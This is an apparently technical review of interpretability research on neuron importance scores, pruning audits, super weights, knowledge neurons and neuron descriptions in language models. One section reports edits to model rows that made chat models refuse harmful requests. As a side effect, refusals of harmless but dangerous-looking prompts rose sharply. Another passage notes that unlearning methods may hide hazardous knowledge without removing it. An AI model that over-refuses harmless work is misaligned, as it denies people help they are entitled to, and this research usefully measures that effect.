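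Three of the scores use a backward pass: LRP, integrated gradients (IG) with 16 steps, and a consensus that averages each row's rank under those two. The others are the average size of the row's weights, the average size of its output ("mean activation"), a version of Wanda that sums the scores of the row's weights, and random numbers. Eswar and colleagues computed the scores on 128 short passages, ranked all of a model's rows in a single list, and measured perplexity on other passages without retraining. The intact Llama model has a perplexity of 10.6.

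| Score | Lowest 5% removed | Lowest 30% removed | Highest 5% removed | Highest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 12.6 | 66 | 3,260,000 | 1,540,000 |
| IG | 13.3 | 98 | 653,000 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 139,874 | 715,000 | 930,749 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 360,083 | 38,100 | 976,078 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | 2,030,000 |
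| Random | 5,647 | 762,286 | 101 | 645,432 |

Eswar and colleagues mostly compared the scores with the lowest 30% removed. At that level, the three scores that use a backward pass did far better than the other four in all five models.

### Differences between broken models

Removing 30% of the rows badly damaged every Llama model. The best perplexity, 66, was six times that of the intact model. Average accuracy on eight standard tests fell from 67.1% to 39.2% with the consensus score, 38.3% with IG and 29.2% with LRP. Random removal left 31.6%, so LRP's choice of rows was no better than chance on these tests.

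The other models were worse. A model that gives every token the same probability has a perplexity equal to the size of its vocabulary, which is 151,936 for the model that Koltcov and colleagues pruned and similar for Llama. Pruning by mean activation therefore left a model about as bad as blind guessing. Pruning by Wanda left one that was even worse, which is possible only if the model puts too much probability on wrong tokens. Comparing two such models probably reveals little about the scores.

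This is a problem for the audit's main measure, the "validity gap", which is the perplexity with the highest-scoring rows removed minus the perplexity with the lowest-scoring rows removed. LRP has by far the largest gap on Llama, 8.3 million. But the second perplexity hardly affects the result. If LRP's fell from 830 to 66, the gap would change by less than 0.01%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a fairer comparison subtracts the losses. The gap is then 10.1 for the consensus, 9.6 for IG, 9.2 for LRP, 1.9 for mean activation and 1.0 for Wanda. LRP drops from first place to third, though the top three are still far ahead of the rest.

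Random scores should have a gap near zero, but their gap was −117,000 on Llama and −5.1 million on another model, Qwen3-8B. Wanda's gap on Qwen3-8B was −9.8 million, and Eswar and colleagues conclude that Wanda inverts the order of importance there. But measured in loss, Wanda's gap is −0.7, which is smaller than the random scores' gap of −1.2. The inversion also appears only among models that are already broken. When only 5% of the rows were removed, Wanda had the order right, with a perplexity of 1,398 without the lowest-scoring rows and 6,857 without the highest.

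The 5% columns are more informative. Llama still worked almost normally after the 68,813 rows with the lowest IG or consensus scores were removed. Even removing the lowest 10% by IG left an average accuracy of 58.4%, against 31.3% when 10% were removed at random. Both scores can therefore be used to identify rows that the model can do without.

The evidence is weaker for high scores, which are the ones explanations depend on. Removing the top 5% of rows by mean activation broke the model as thoroughly as removing the top 5% by IG, so this test gives no reason to prefer IG for identifying important rows. LRP looks better than IG at 30%, with a perplexity of 8.3 million against 1.4 million, but the order reverses at 35%. One batch of random removals at 5% left a perplexity of 101 and another left 5,647, probably because a few rows are vital and only some random draws include them. Removing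 the top 5% by some score could break the model just because those few are among the 68,813 rows removed, even if the score ranked the others badly.

Smaller steps would help, as in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), which removes the highest-ranked neurons in growing batches to find how few are enough to cripple a model. Another option is to keep the highest-scoring parts and replace the rest, as in the tests of circuits, but to vary how many parts are kept. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains the scores to do well on this test. Each training step picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring parts mostly as they are, blends the others towards their values on a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. On a public benchmark, the learned ranking beat IG, first-order estimates and a version of LRP.

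The benchmark's main measure, faithfulness averaged over set sizes, is a poor guide to small sets. Sizes between 50% and 100% of the network make up half of the average, so a random order gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from 0 to 1 over that range. A set that exactly reproduces the model's preference has a faithfulness of 1, but the learned order averaged 5.6, so many of its sets must greatly exaggerate the preference. The study therefore adds a second measure, which uses accuracy and gives small sets more weight. Training scores on the test also has a more basic problem. Khakzar and colleagues showed that a search for neurons that preserve the output can choose neurons that had no part in producing it.

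### Right rows or right layers

Removing LRP's choice of rows from Llama left a perplexity of 830, far better than the 762,286 left by removing random rows from the whole model. But Eswar and colleagues got a better perplexity, 459, by removing as many rows from each layer as LRP had and choosing them at random within the layer. The same control for IG left 1,301, much worse than IG's 98.

LRP's large advantage over random removal thus came from its selection of layers, since its selection within those layers was worse than chance. IG selected well both across and within layers. The pattern was the same on Qwen3-8B. Averaging LRP's ranks with a shuffled list also improved its result on Llama, from 830 to 119. A shuffled list adds no information about the rows, so LRP had probably ranked some vital rows near the bottom, and the averaging moved a few of them up.

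Eswar and colleagues report no such control for Wanda or mean activation. Both methods may have failed because they removed too much from sensitive layers. People normally use Wanda to compare only weights that feed the same neuron, so the 360,083 figure doesn't measure how well it works when used that way.

Yeom and colleagues found the same problem in 2019, when they compared LRP with first-order (Taylor), gradient and weight-size scores in image classifiers. The other three methods did substantially worse than LRP unless their scores were rescaled in each layer. Without rescaling, pruning sometimes emptied a layer and disconnected the input from the output. LRP needed no rescaling because its scores add up to the same total in every layer.

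Their comparison also shows how retraining hides poor choices of filters. After they removed 30% of the filters of the VGG-16 classifier and retrained it on small photographs, accuracy was between 93.0% and 93.5% with all four scores. Without retraining, on a task with three classes and ten images of each, LRP gave accuracy up to 62 percentage points higher than the first-order score in one network and up to 52 points higher in another. This was strong evidence that LRP could find filters the network can do without. But the two scores removed filters from different layers, and the comparison had no control that matched the number removed from each layer, so the choice of layers may explain some of LRP's lead here too.

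### Stable rankings

Researchers sometimes check a score by computing it again on other data. If the ranking barely changes, they take it to be reliable. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from 8 passages of text with rankings from 128:

| Score | Rank correlation between the two | Perplexity with the lowest 30% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
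| IG | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |

Wanda's ranking was the most stable but gave the worst result. It is stable because it depends heavily on the sizes of the weights, which are the same whatever text the model reads. A ranking by weight size alone would have a correlation of exactly 1 across texts, and so would a list of random numbers drawn once and reused. A score can therefore be repeatable and still be wrong about which parts of the network matter.

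An unstable ranking isn't necessarily bad either. When Eswar and colleagues computed LRP on a different collection of texts, many rows entered or left the lowest 30%, but removing the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 732 instead of 830. If a model has many rows it can do without, their order can change without making the ranking worse.

Explanations depend on which neurons score highest, and a correlation over the whole ranking can't show whether those neurons stay the same. Yeom and colleagues trained small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons to classify points in a plane, and computed each score from different random samples of ten points per class. LRP rankings from different samples had a correlation of only about 0.15, but 93% to 94% of their 250 highest-scoring neurons were the same. With the first-order score, only about half of the top 250 were the same, so an explanation based on it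 would have depended on which points were sampled.

These small networks are also an early example of two scoring methods picking different neurons that can be removed with little effect. Removing the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons by either LRP or weight size left the networks' classifications largely intact. The two methods' 250 lowest-scoring neurons overlapped by 0.2% to 9.8%, while two random sets would share 8.3%. The networks had been trained with dropout, which encourages this kind of redundancy.

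### Rows that make a model refuse

The audit's second part asks whether the scores can find rows behind a specific behaviour. Chat models sometimes comply with harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make four such models refuse:

1. They took 64 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless.
2. For each request, they scored how much every row favoured openings such as "Sure" over openings such as "Unfortunately".
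3. They looked for rows that favoured compliance more strongly on the harmful requests than on the harmless ones, and lowered the scores of rows that matter for ordinary text.
4. They zeroed the highest-scoring rows, usually between 0.5% and 10% of the total, and tested the model on 500 new requests of each kind.

Removing the rows chosen using LRP, IG or the consensus made the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refuse 82% to 95% of requests involving hate or crime, and at most 8% of the matching harmless ones. The intact model had refused 49% of the hate requests, and removing the rows with the highest mean activation lowered this to 12%.

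A layer-matched control for LRP removed equally many random rows from each layer:

| Type of request | Rows removed | Refusals without LRP's rows | Refusals without random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

This shows that losing so many rows at those depths isn't enough to make a model refuse. If anything, general damage makes it refuse less. But the size of the difference is misleading, because LRP's rows were chosen to spare ordinary language and the random rows were not. Many of the control models may have been too damaged to write a refusal. Removing a random 10% of rows from the base model left a perplexity above 20,000. Compared with the intact model, which is a better baseline, the gain on hate is about 33 percentage points instead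 of 54. A stronger control would remove random rows that matter as little for ordinary text as LRP's rows do.

The removed rows evidently affected more than the model's responses to harmful requests. After the edits, refusals on 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics, originally 51%, fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the edits aimed at hate and crime, and to zero after LRP's edits aimed at medical and legal requests.

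LRP and IG gave these results with largely different rows. Only 3% to 6% of the rows that at least one method put in its top 1% were in the top 1% of both. Eswar and colleagues therefore call a score faithful if removing its top rows is enough to produce the effect and removing random rows from the same layers doesn't produce it. They do not claim that removing those particular rows is the only way to produce the effect.

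The model stopped complying when LRP's rows were removed, which supports the claim that its compliance depended on those rows as a group. Removing IG's rows also stopped it from complying, so the experiment doesn't support the claim that compliance depended on LRP's rows *rather than* others. It also doesn't show that each row in the group contributed. In Yavuz's experiments with groups of 12 neurons, a few of the neurons were often enough to change an answer.

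### Whether the shock of removal cancels out

Eswar and colleagues also respond to the objection that removal puts a network in a state that never occurred in training. They argue mainly that both halves of the test zero the same number of rows, so any general disruption is the same in both and cancels when one perplexity is subtracted from the other.

This would be true if the shock depended only on the number of rows zeroed. But zeroing a row that supplies a large constant disrupts the later layers far more than zeroing one whose output is always close to zero. A good score will rank the first row near the top and the second near the bottom, so most of the shock will come from zeroing the top-ranked rows. Random rows rarely supply such a constant, so comparing against them doesn't correct for this, and the audit doesn't include mean replacement.

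The objection is weaker for low-scoring rows. If a model still works after losing 68,813 of them, the removal can't have disrupted it much. The objection is also weaker for the refusal experiment, because a model that refuses fluently and still answers most ordinary requests is not simply broken. The objection mainly affects the claim that the highest-scoring rows carry the most information.

### Scoring again after each removal

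Redundancy causes a further problem for these tests. A ranking made on the intact network becomes outdated as neurons disappear, because the loss of one can make its backup essential. Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad (2025), in *C-SWAP*, therefore measure and prune in the same pass. Their method starts near the output of an image classifier and works back towards the input. It disconnects one neuron at a time and measures how the probability of the right class changes on 128 images per class. A statistical test at the 5% level then puts the neuron in one of three categories:

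- Neutral neurons have no significant effect on any class.
- Critical neurons have a significant effect on at least one class, and removing them makes predictions worse on average.
- Detrimental neurons also have a significant effect on at least one class, but removing them makes predictions better on average.

The method deletes neutral and detrimental neurons immediately, so it measures every later neuron in the network that remains. It removed about half the weights of one classifier with no loss of accuracy and no retraining. Bauvin and colleagues use the area under the accuracy curve to measure how well accuracy holds up during pruning. Averaged over four classifiers, the area was 67.5 for C-SWAP, 39.9 for IG and 27.4 for random removal. LRP ran on only three of the classifiers, where it averaged about 40, compared with 73.5 for C-SWAP.

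This lead came from measuring the effects again as the network shrank, not from measuring them instead of estimating them. When Bauvin and colleagues used the same measurements to rank the neurons only once, before any pruning, the result was 39.7, no better than IG. Scoring only once may also be why LRP and IG did worse than random removal on the 50-layer classifier ResNet-50. Yeom and colleagues had found that LRP worked well on that network, but they removed 5% of the filters at a time and scored the rest again.

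C-SWAP's categories are designed for safe pruning, although they sound like explanations. All four classifiers had ten classes. If the tests for each class are independent, a neuron with no effect has a 40% chance of passing a test at the 5% significance level for at least one class. Keeping such a neuron does little harm when pruning, but an explanation that calls it critical is wrong. In the shallowest network, which had 18 layers, the method labelled 76% of the neurons critical and only 1.5% neutral.

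The "detrimental" label depends on an average across classes, so it can be given to a neuron that helps with one of them. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the probability of the right answer by 10% for cats and raises it by 2% for each of the other nine classes. The average change is a gain of 0.8%, so the method would call the neuron detrimental and delete it, although it helps the network to recognise cats. The network is also already partly pruned when most neurons are tested, so a neuron labelled critical may have become critical only after the method deleted another neuron that could do the same job.

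## What an importance score does and does not explain

If a score has passed these tests and removing a neuron reliably changes a decision, the network depended on that neuron. To conclude that the neuron explains the decision, one also has to assume that it matters more to this decision than to others, that it does something related to the subject of the decision, and that a person can describe what it does. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the score is accurate.

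### Weights that every decision needs

Sometimes a decision depends on a single number because every decision does. Yu, Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). They set one weight to zero, then restored it and removed the 7,000 largest of the other weights instead:

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity |
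|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.08 |

After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model assigns "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. By this test, the weight is responsible for "cold", but it is just as responsible for the model's answers to prompts unrelated to weather.

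The super weight is one of the numbers in the output vector of a neuron in an early layer. Both the weight and the neuron's activation are unusually large, and their product puts a huge value in one position of the residual stream. That value stays through all later layers and is the same size for every prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks this value by 75%.

Yu and colleagues then restored the huge value but not the weight. Average accuracy rose to 50.1%, recovering about 42% of the loss, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways. The true recovery may be smaller, because two of the seven accuracies reported for this condition match the intact model's to the last digit, which looks like a copying error.

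Later work suggests why a model needs such huge values for everything. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), argues that they produce nearly constant internal vectors, which in effect serve as extra parameters of the model. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that prevented the huge values from forming in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by deleting what the first layer's MLP block adds to the first token. The model then had no attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, proposes that the huge values work with normalisation to rescale everything else.

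If the value is nearly constant, the score again depends on what replaces it. Replacing the neuron's activation on that token with its mean for the same token would probably do little damage, so the neuron would get a low score.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models, including OLMo-7B, where perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they removed weights chosen only for their size, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal, but their search by size could have missed super weights, which Yu and colleagues had found by looking for spikes in the activations. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are similarly pivotal in mixture-of-experts models.

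Scoring a neuron or weight on unrelated decisions as well can show whether it matters to many decisions or to one in particular. If removing a weight lowers the logit of "cold" by 5, and also lowers the logit of the right answer by about 5 on prompts about chemistry or football, its score does not explain why the model chose "cold".

### A transistor that only one game needs

A part can also matter to only one task without having that task as its function. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed this with a machine that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, the Apple I's processor, removing one transistor at a time and checking whether the processor could still start each of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

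Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining transistors, about 385, stopped only one or two games. Some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who knew nothing about computers might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations such as addition, and none is specialised for a game. Suppose one of them carries a 1 from the seventh binary digit to the eighth when the processor adds two numbers. If only Donkey Kong needs this carry while it starts up, only Donkey Kong will fail without the transistor. The experiment shows which of the three games use the carry, and a fourth might use it too.

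"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated one operation, such as a calculation, at every step. Comparing prompts that differ in only one way serves a similar purpose in language models.

Even a correct label may explain little. In the parable *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer. All the computers with no picture have damaged video cards, so the neuropsychologist concludes that the card is necessary for the display. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the card produces a picture.

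The comparison with a processor has limits because engineers design transistors to be general-purpose, whereas training can make a neuron specialise. Researchers can also check whether it has. In Bau and colleagues' experiments, the filters that mattered for recognising ski resorts also responded to snow and mountains, which is separate evidence of what they do. A transformer's neuron always adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, so one can calculate which words that vector makes more likely. The processor experiment is therefore an argument against inferring a part's function from removals alone.

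### Neurons said to store facts

The best-known attempt to infer the functions of a language model's neurons from their importance scores is *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). In it, Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that a model stores each fact it has learned, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, in a few MLP neurons. They studied BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in a sentence.

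"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising only that neuron's activation from zero to its actual value. Computed exactly, this score equals how much the right answer's probability drops when the neuron is set to zero. The paper kept neurons that scored highly on many paraphrases of the same fact, and adjusted the threshold until two to five were left. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

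In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They looked for neurons behind the choice between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" before a noun, and again found very few. The same neuron in BERT turned up for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Suppressing it also made other plural words less likely, including "both" and "several", which they had not used in the search.

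The neuron's effect did not quite match the grammatical rule, though. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, and although that word appears more often with plurals, it can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in which words go together, rather than knowledge.

The effects were also small. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. In earlier tests of facts on other models, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases. These results are good evidence that a few neurons don't control the answer by themselves, but weaker evidence that those neurons store nothing, because others may hold the same information and make up for the loss.

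In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found a more direct problem in the last layer of GPT-2 small. Balogh scored the layer's 3,072 neurons on 20 prompts about different facts and took the top 20 neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. A neuron that stored the fact about Paris should not also rank highly for Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold. Requiring a neuron to score highly on every paraphrase of a fact doesn't exclude neurons like these, since they score highly on most prompts.

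Setting the top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh attributes the rise to these neurons pushing the model towards common words such as "the", and says the facts reach the last layer from the attention heads. The neurons therefore influence the answer without storing it.

The rise is still puzzling, because a high score under the original definition means removing the neuron lowers the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact when they are removed together, or the scores were computed somewhat differently. The experiment also covers only 20 prompts and one layer of a small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the result applies to BERT.

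Some neurons seem to be tied to particular subjects. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) used different questions about the same person or thing and often found a few neurons in early layers that give the model access to its stored facts about that subject. It did not find such neurons for every subject, and the model may have other routes to those facts. Such a neuron would be equally important for questions about a person's birthplace and job. Its score on the birthplace question alone would not distinguish it from a neuron that stores the birthplace.

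### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Researchers often try to confirm that they have found the right part of a model by editing it. If the edit changes the model's answer, they take this as evidence that the part stored the old answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

They first located each fact with causal tracing, which restores information instead of removing it. For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Copying the original output of a few neighbouring MLP blocks into the noisy run brings some of it back:

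tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(original) − p(noisy))

If the probability returns to 0.46, the effect is about 0.5. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that changes one weight matrix in a chosen layer to make the model state a falsehood, and measured how well each edit worked.

The edits did not work best in layers with a large tracing effect, as they should have if facts were easiest to change where they are stored. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 in the layer that ROME normally edits and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

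This is partly because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Since an edit to nearly any layer can change the answer, a successful edit to one layer doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there. Hase and colleagues also tried an edit that resembles tracing more closely, in which the model has to give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing predicted the success of this edit to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

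The experiment shows that the place where a model stores a fact can differ from the place where an edit can change its output. It concerns whole layers, not neurons, and doesn't show that causal tracing locates facts wrongly.

Edits can also be narrower than they appear. Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also changed the model's answer for the capital of Canada to Rome, and objected that it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This second test is less convincing, because a city could be the capital of two countries, and "Italy" would still be correct.

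Similarly, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines methods that train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model that stops giving an answer may still have the information.

Importance is also a poor guide to which weights to train. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised it to 64.2%. They call all the large weights super weights, but Yu and colleagues had identified only two in this model, so the result is about large weights in general. Training the large weights may have failed because changing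 weights on which so much depends disturbs everything else the model does.

### Several concepts in one neuron

The question of what a given neuron does may have no good answer if neurons are the wrong units to describe. The main reason to think they are the wrong units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

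In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons could also represent three concepts with one neuron each, but the number of pairs grows quickly as neurons are added. The 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B form about 103 million pairs.

The code works well only if few of the concepts are present at the same time. If a text mentions a cat and some bread, all three neurons fire, which also signals a chair. Small networks can learn similar codes. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a network had to represent 400 features with 30 neurons.

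Removal scores are still correct under superposition. Removing neuron 1 breaks up the pairs for both "cat" and "chair", and the score correctly predicts the damage. But calling neuron 1 the cat neuron would be a mistake, because it is equally important for "chair" and represents neither by itself. An explanation that lists important neurons one by one would miss the combinations that represent concepts.

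For several years, many researchers therefore stopped trying to interpret neurons directly. They trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to convert a model's activations into a larger set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can also score features by removing them, but the second network only approximates the original, so its errors may affect explanations based on features.

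There seemed to be strong evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated how understandable the neurons of a small language model were, on a scale up to 14, and the median score was 0.

### The debate of late 2026

Several groups have recently argued that researchers should reconsider studying neurons. Arora and colleagues found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the hard-to-understand neurons in InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were understandable, compared with 99% to 100% in a version with a changed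 architecture but the same size and training data.

In language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

These numbers depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that has grown offshoots, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers also depend on how many weak activations one includes.

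Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that chooses a few experts in each layer for every token. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

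The 7.8% figure excludes the neurons in each layer's shared expert, which is always on and was left intact. When inneratom-ai counted those neurons too, the share of active neurons kept was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

The reply also ran the test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. The pattern in the Gemma 3 models, where the largest needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest but a larger number, also held in three other families:

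| Model family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

The number of neurons in an explanation matters more to a reader than the share, because nobody can read 286,000 neurons for one token. But explaining a choice between two answers can take far fewer, such as roughly 200 for verb agreement.

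Neither result shows whether neurons have clear meanings. In the example with cat, chair and bread, only two of the three neurons are active for any one concept, but each neuron is active for two concepts. A network can therefore use few neurons at a time and still have superposition.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons' meaning more directly, by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

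One example is a neuron in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These are unrelated jobs if judged by the inputs, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output.

The neuron would get a high importance score on the question about passwords, but the score wouldn't show what the neuron does. Its output shows that it supplies a name, whereas someone who saw only the score might conclude that it stores knowledge about computer security. Explaining why the model produced that name would also require finding out what activated the neuron, which would differ between the two questions.

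Many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. Each of them may be understandable even though no single one stores the fact. An explanation would then have to describe how they work together.

All these results also depend on the text that researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks whether Goodfire's findings would hold for gibberish, for prompts designed to break a model's safeguards, and for patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text might do something else on these inputs. Unexpected behaviour on unusual inputs is one of the main things people want interpretability to explain.

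### Restoring the damage from a description

A description of a neuron can sound right without explaining why the neuron is important. Niu and colleagues noted in 2024 that even the most confident descriptions written by language models had high error rates and little or no causal effect when researchers checked them.

Tigges and colleagues use a test that connects the description to the importance score:

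1. AI agents study a neuron and describe in words what activates it.
2. Another model reads the description and a passage of text, and estimates the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The researchers remove the neuron and measure the damage.
4. They put the estimated activations in its place and measure how much of the damage disappears.

Estimates based on the description should repair most of the damage if the description captures what the network needs from the neuron, and little if it is wrong. For strong activations, the estimates repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

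Tigges and colleagues measure the 73% against the best possible result of the procedure, not against all the damage. In an invented example, removing a neuron raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. The procedure can at best bring it down to 2.02, and the estimated activations bring it down to 2.04. They therefore undo 0.06 of the damage, which is 75% of the possible 0.08 but only 60% of the total 0.10.

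The restoration test improves on two easier ones. In the first, a model used the descriptions to tell passages where a neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, but random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. In the second, models used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something that activates the neuron, but other things might activate it too. The restoration test also penalises a description for getting the strength of the activation wrong, and it penalises errors more where they do more damage.

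It still needs a control for neurons that supply a constant, because the description "always active at about 5" could undo nearly all the damage from setting such a neuron to zero. The description should be compared with the neuron's mean activation. If the mean undoes 70% of the damage and the description undoes 73%, the description adds very little.

The 73% also applies only to strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence there, so this is a sensible place to start. But many weak activations can add up, and a neuron might affect a particular decision through an activation that the description doesn't cover.

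Finally, the test checks a description of when a neuron fires, not of what the rest of the network does with its output. A description could undo all the damage without explaining how the network uses the neuron. Explaining the "John" neuron would require knowing both what the two questions have in common that activates it and how adding "John" leads to the answer. Shone and Dunlap's second study used both kinds of information to choose neurons. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, which suggests that the descriptions captured real effects. However, they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.
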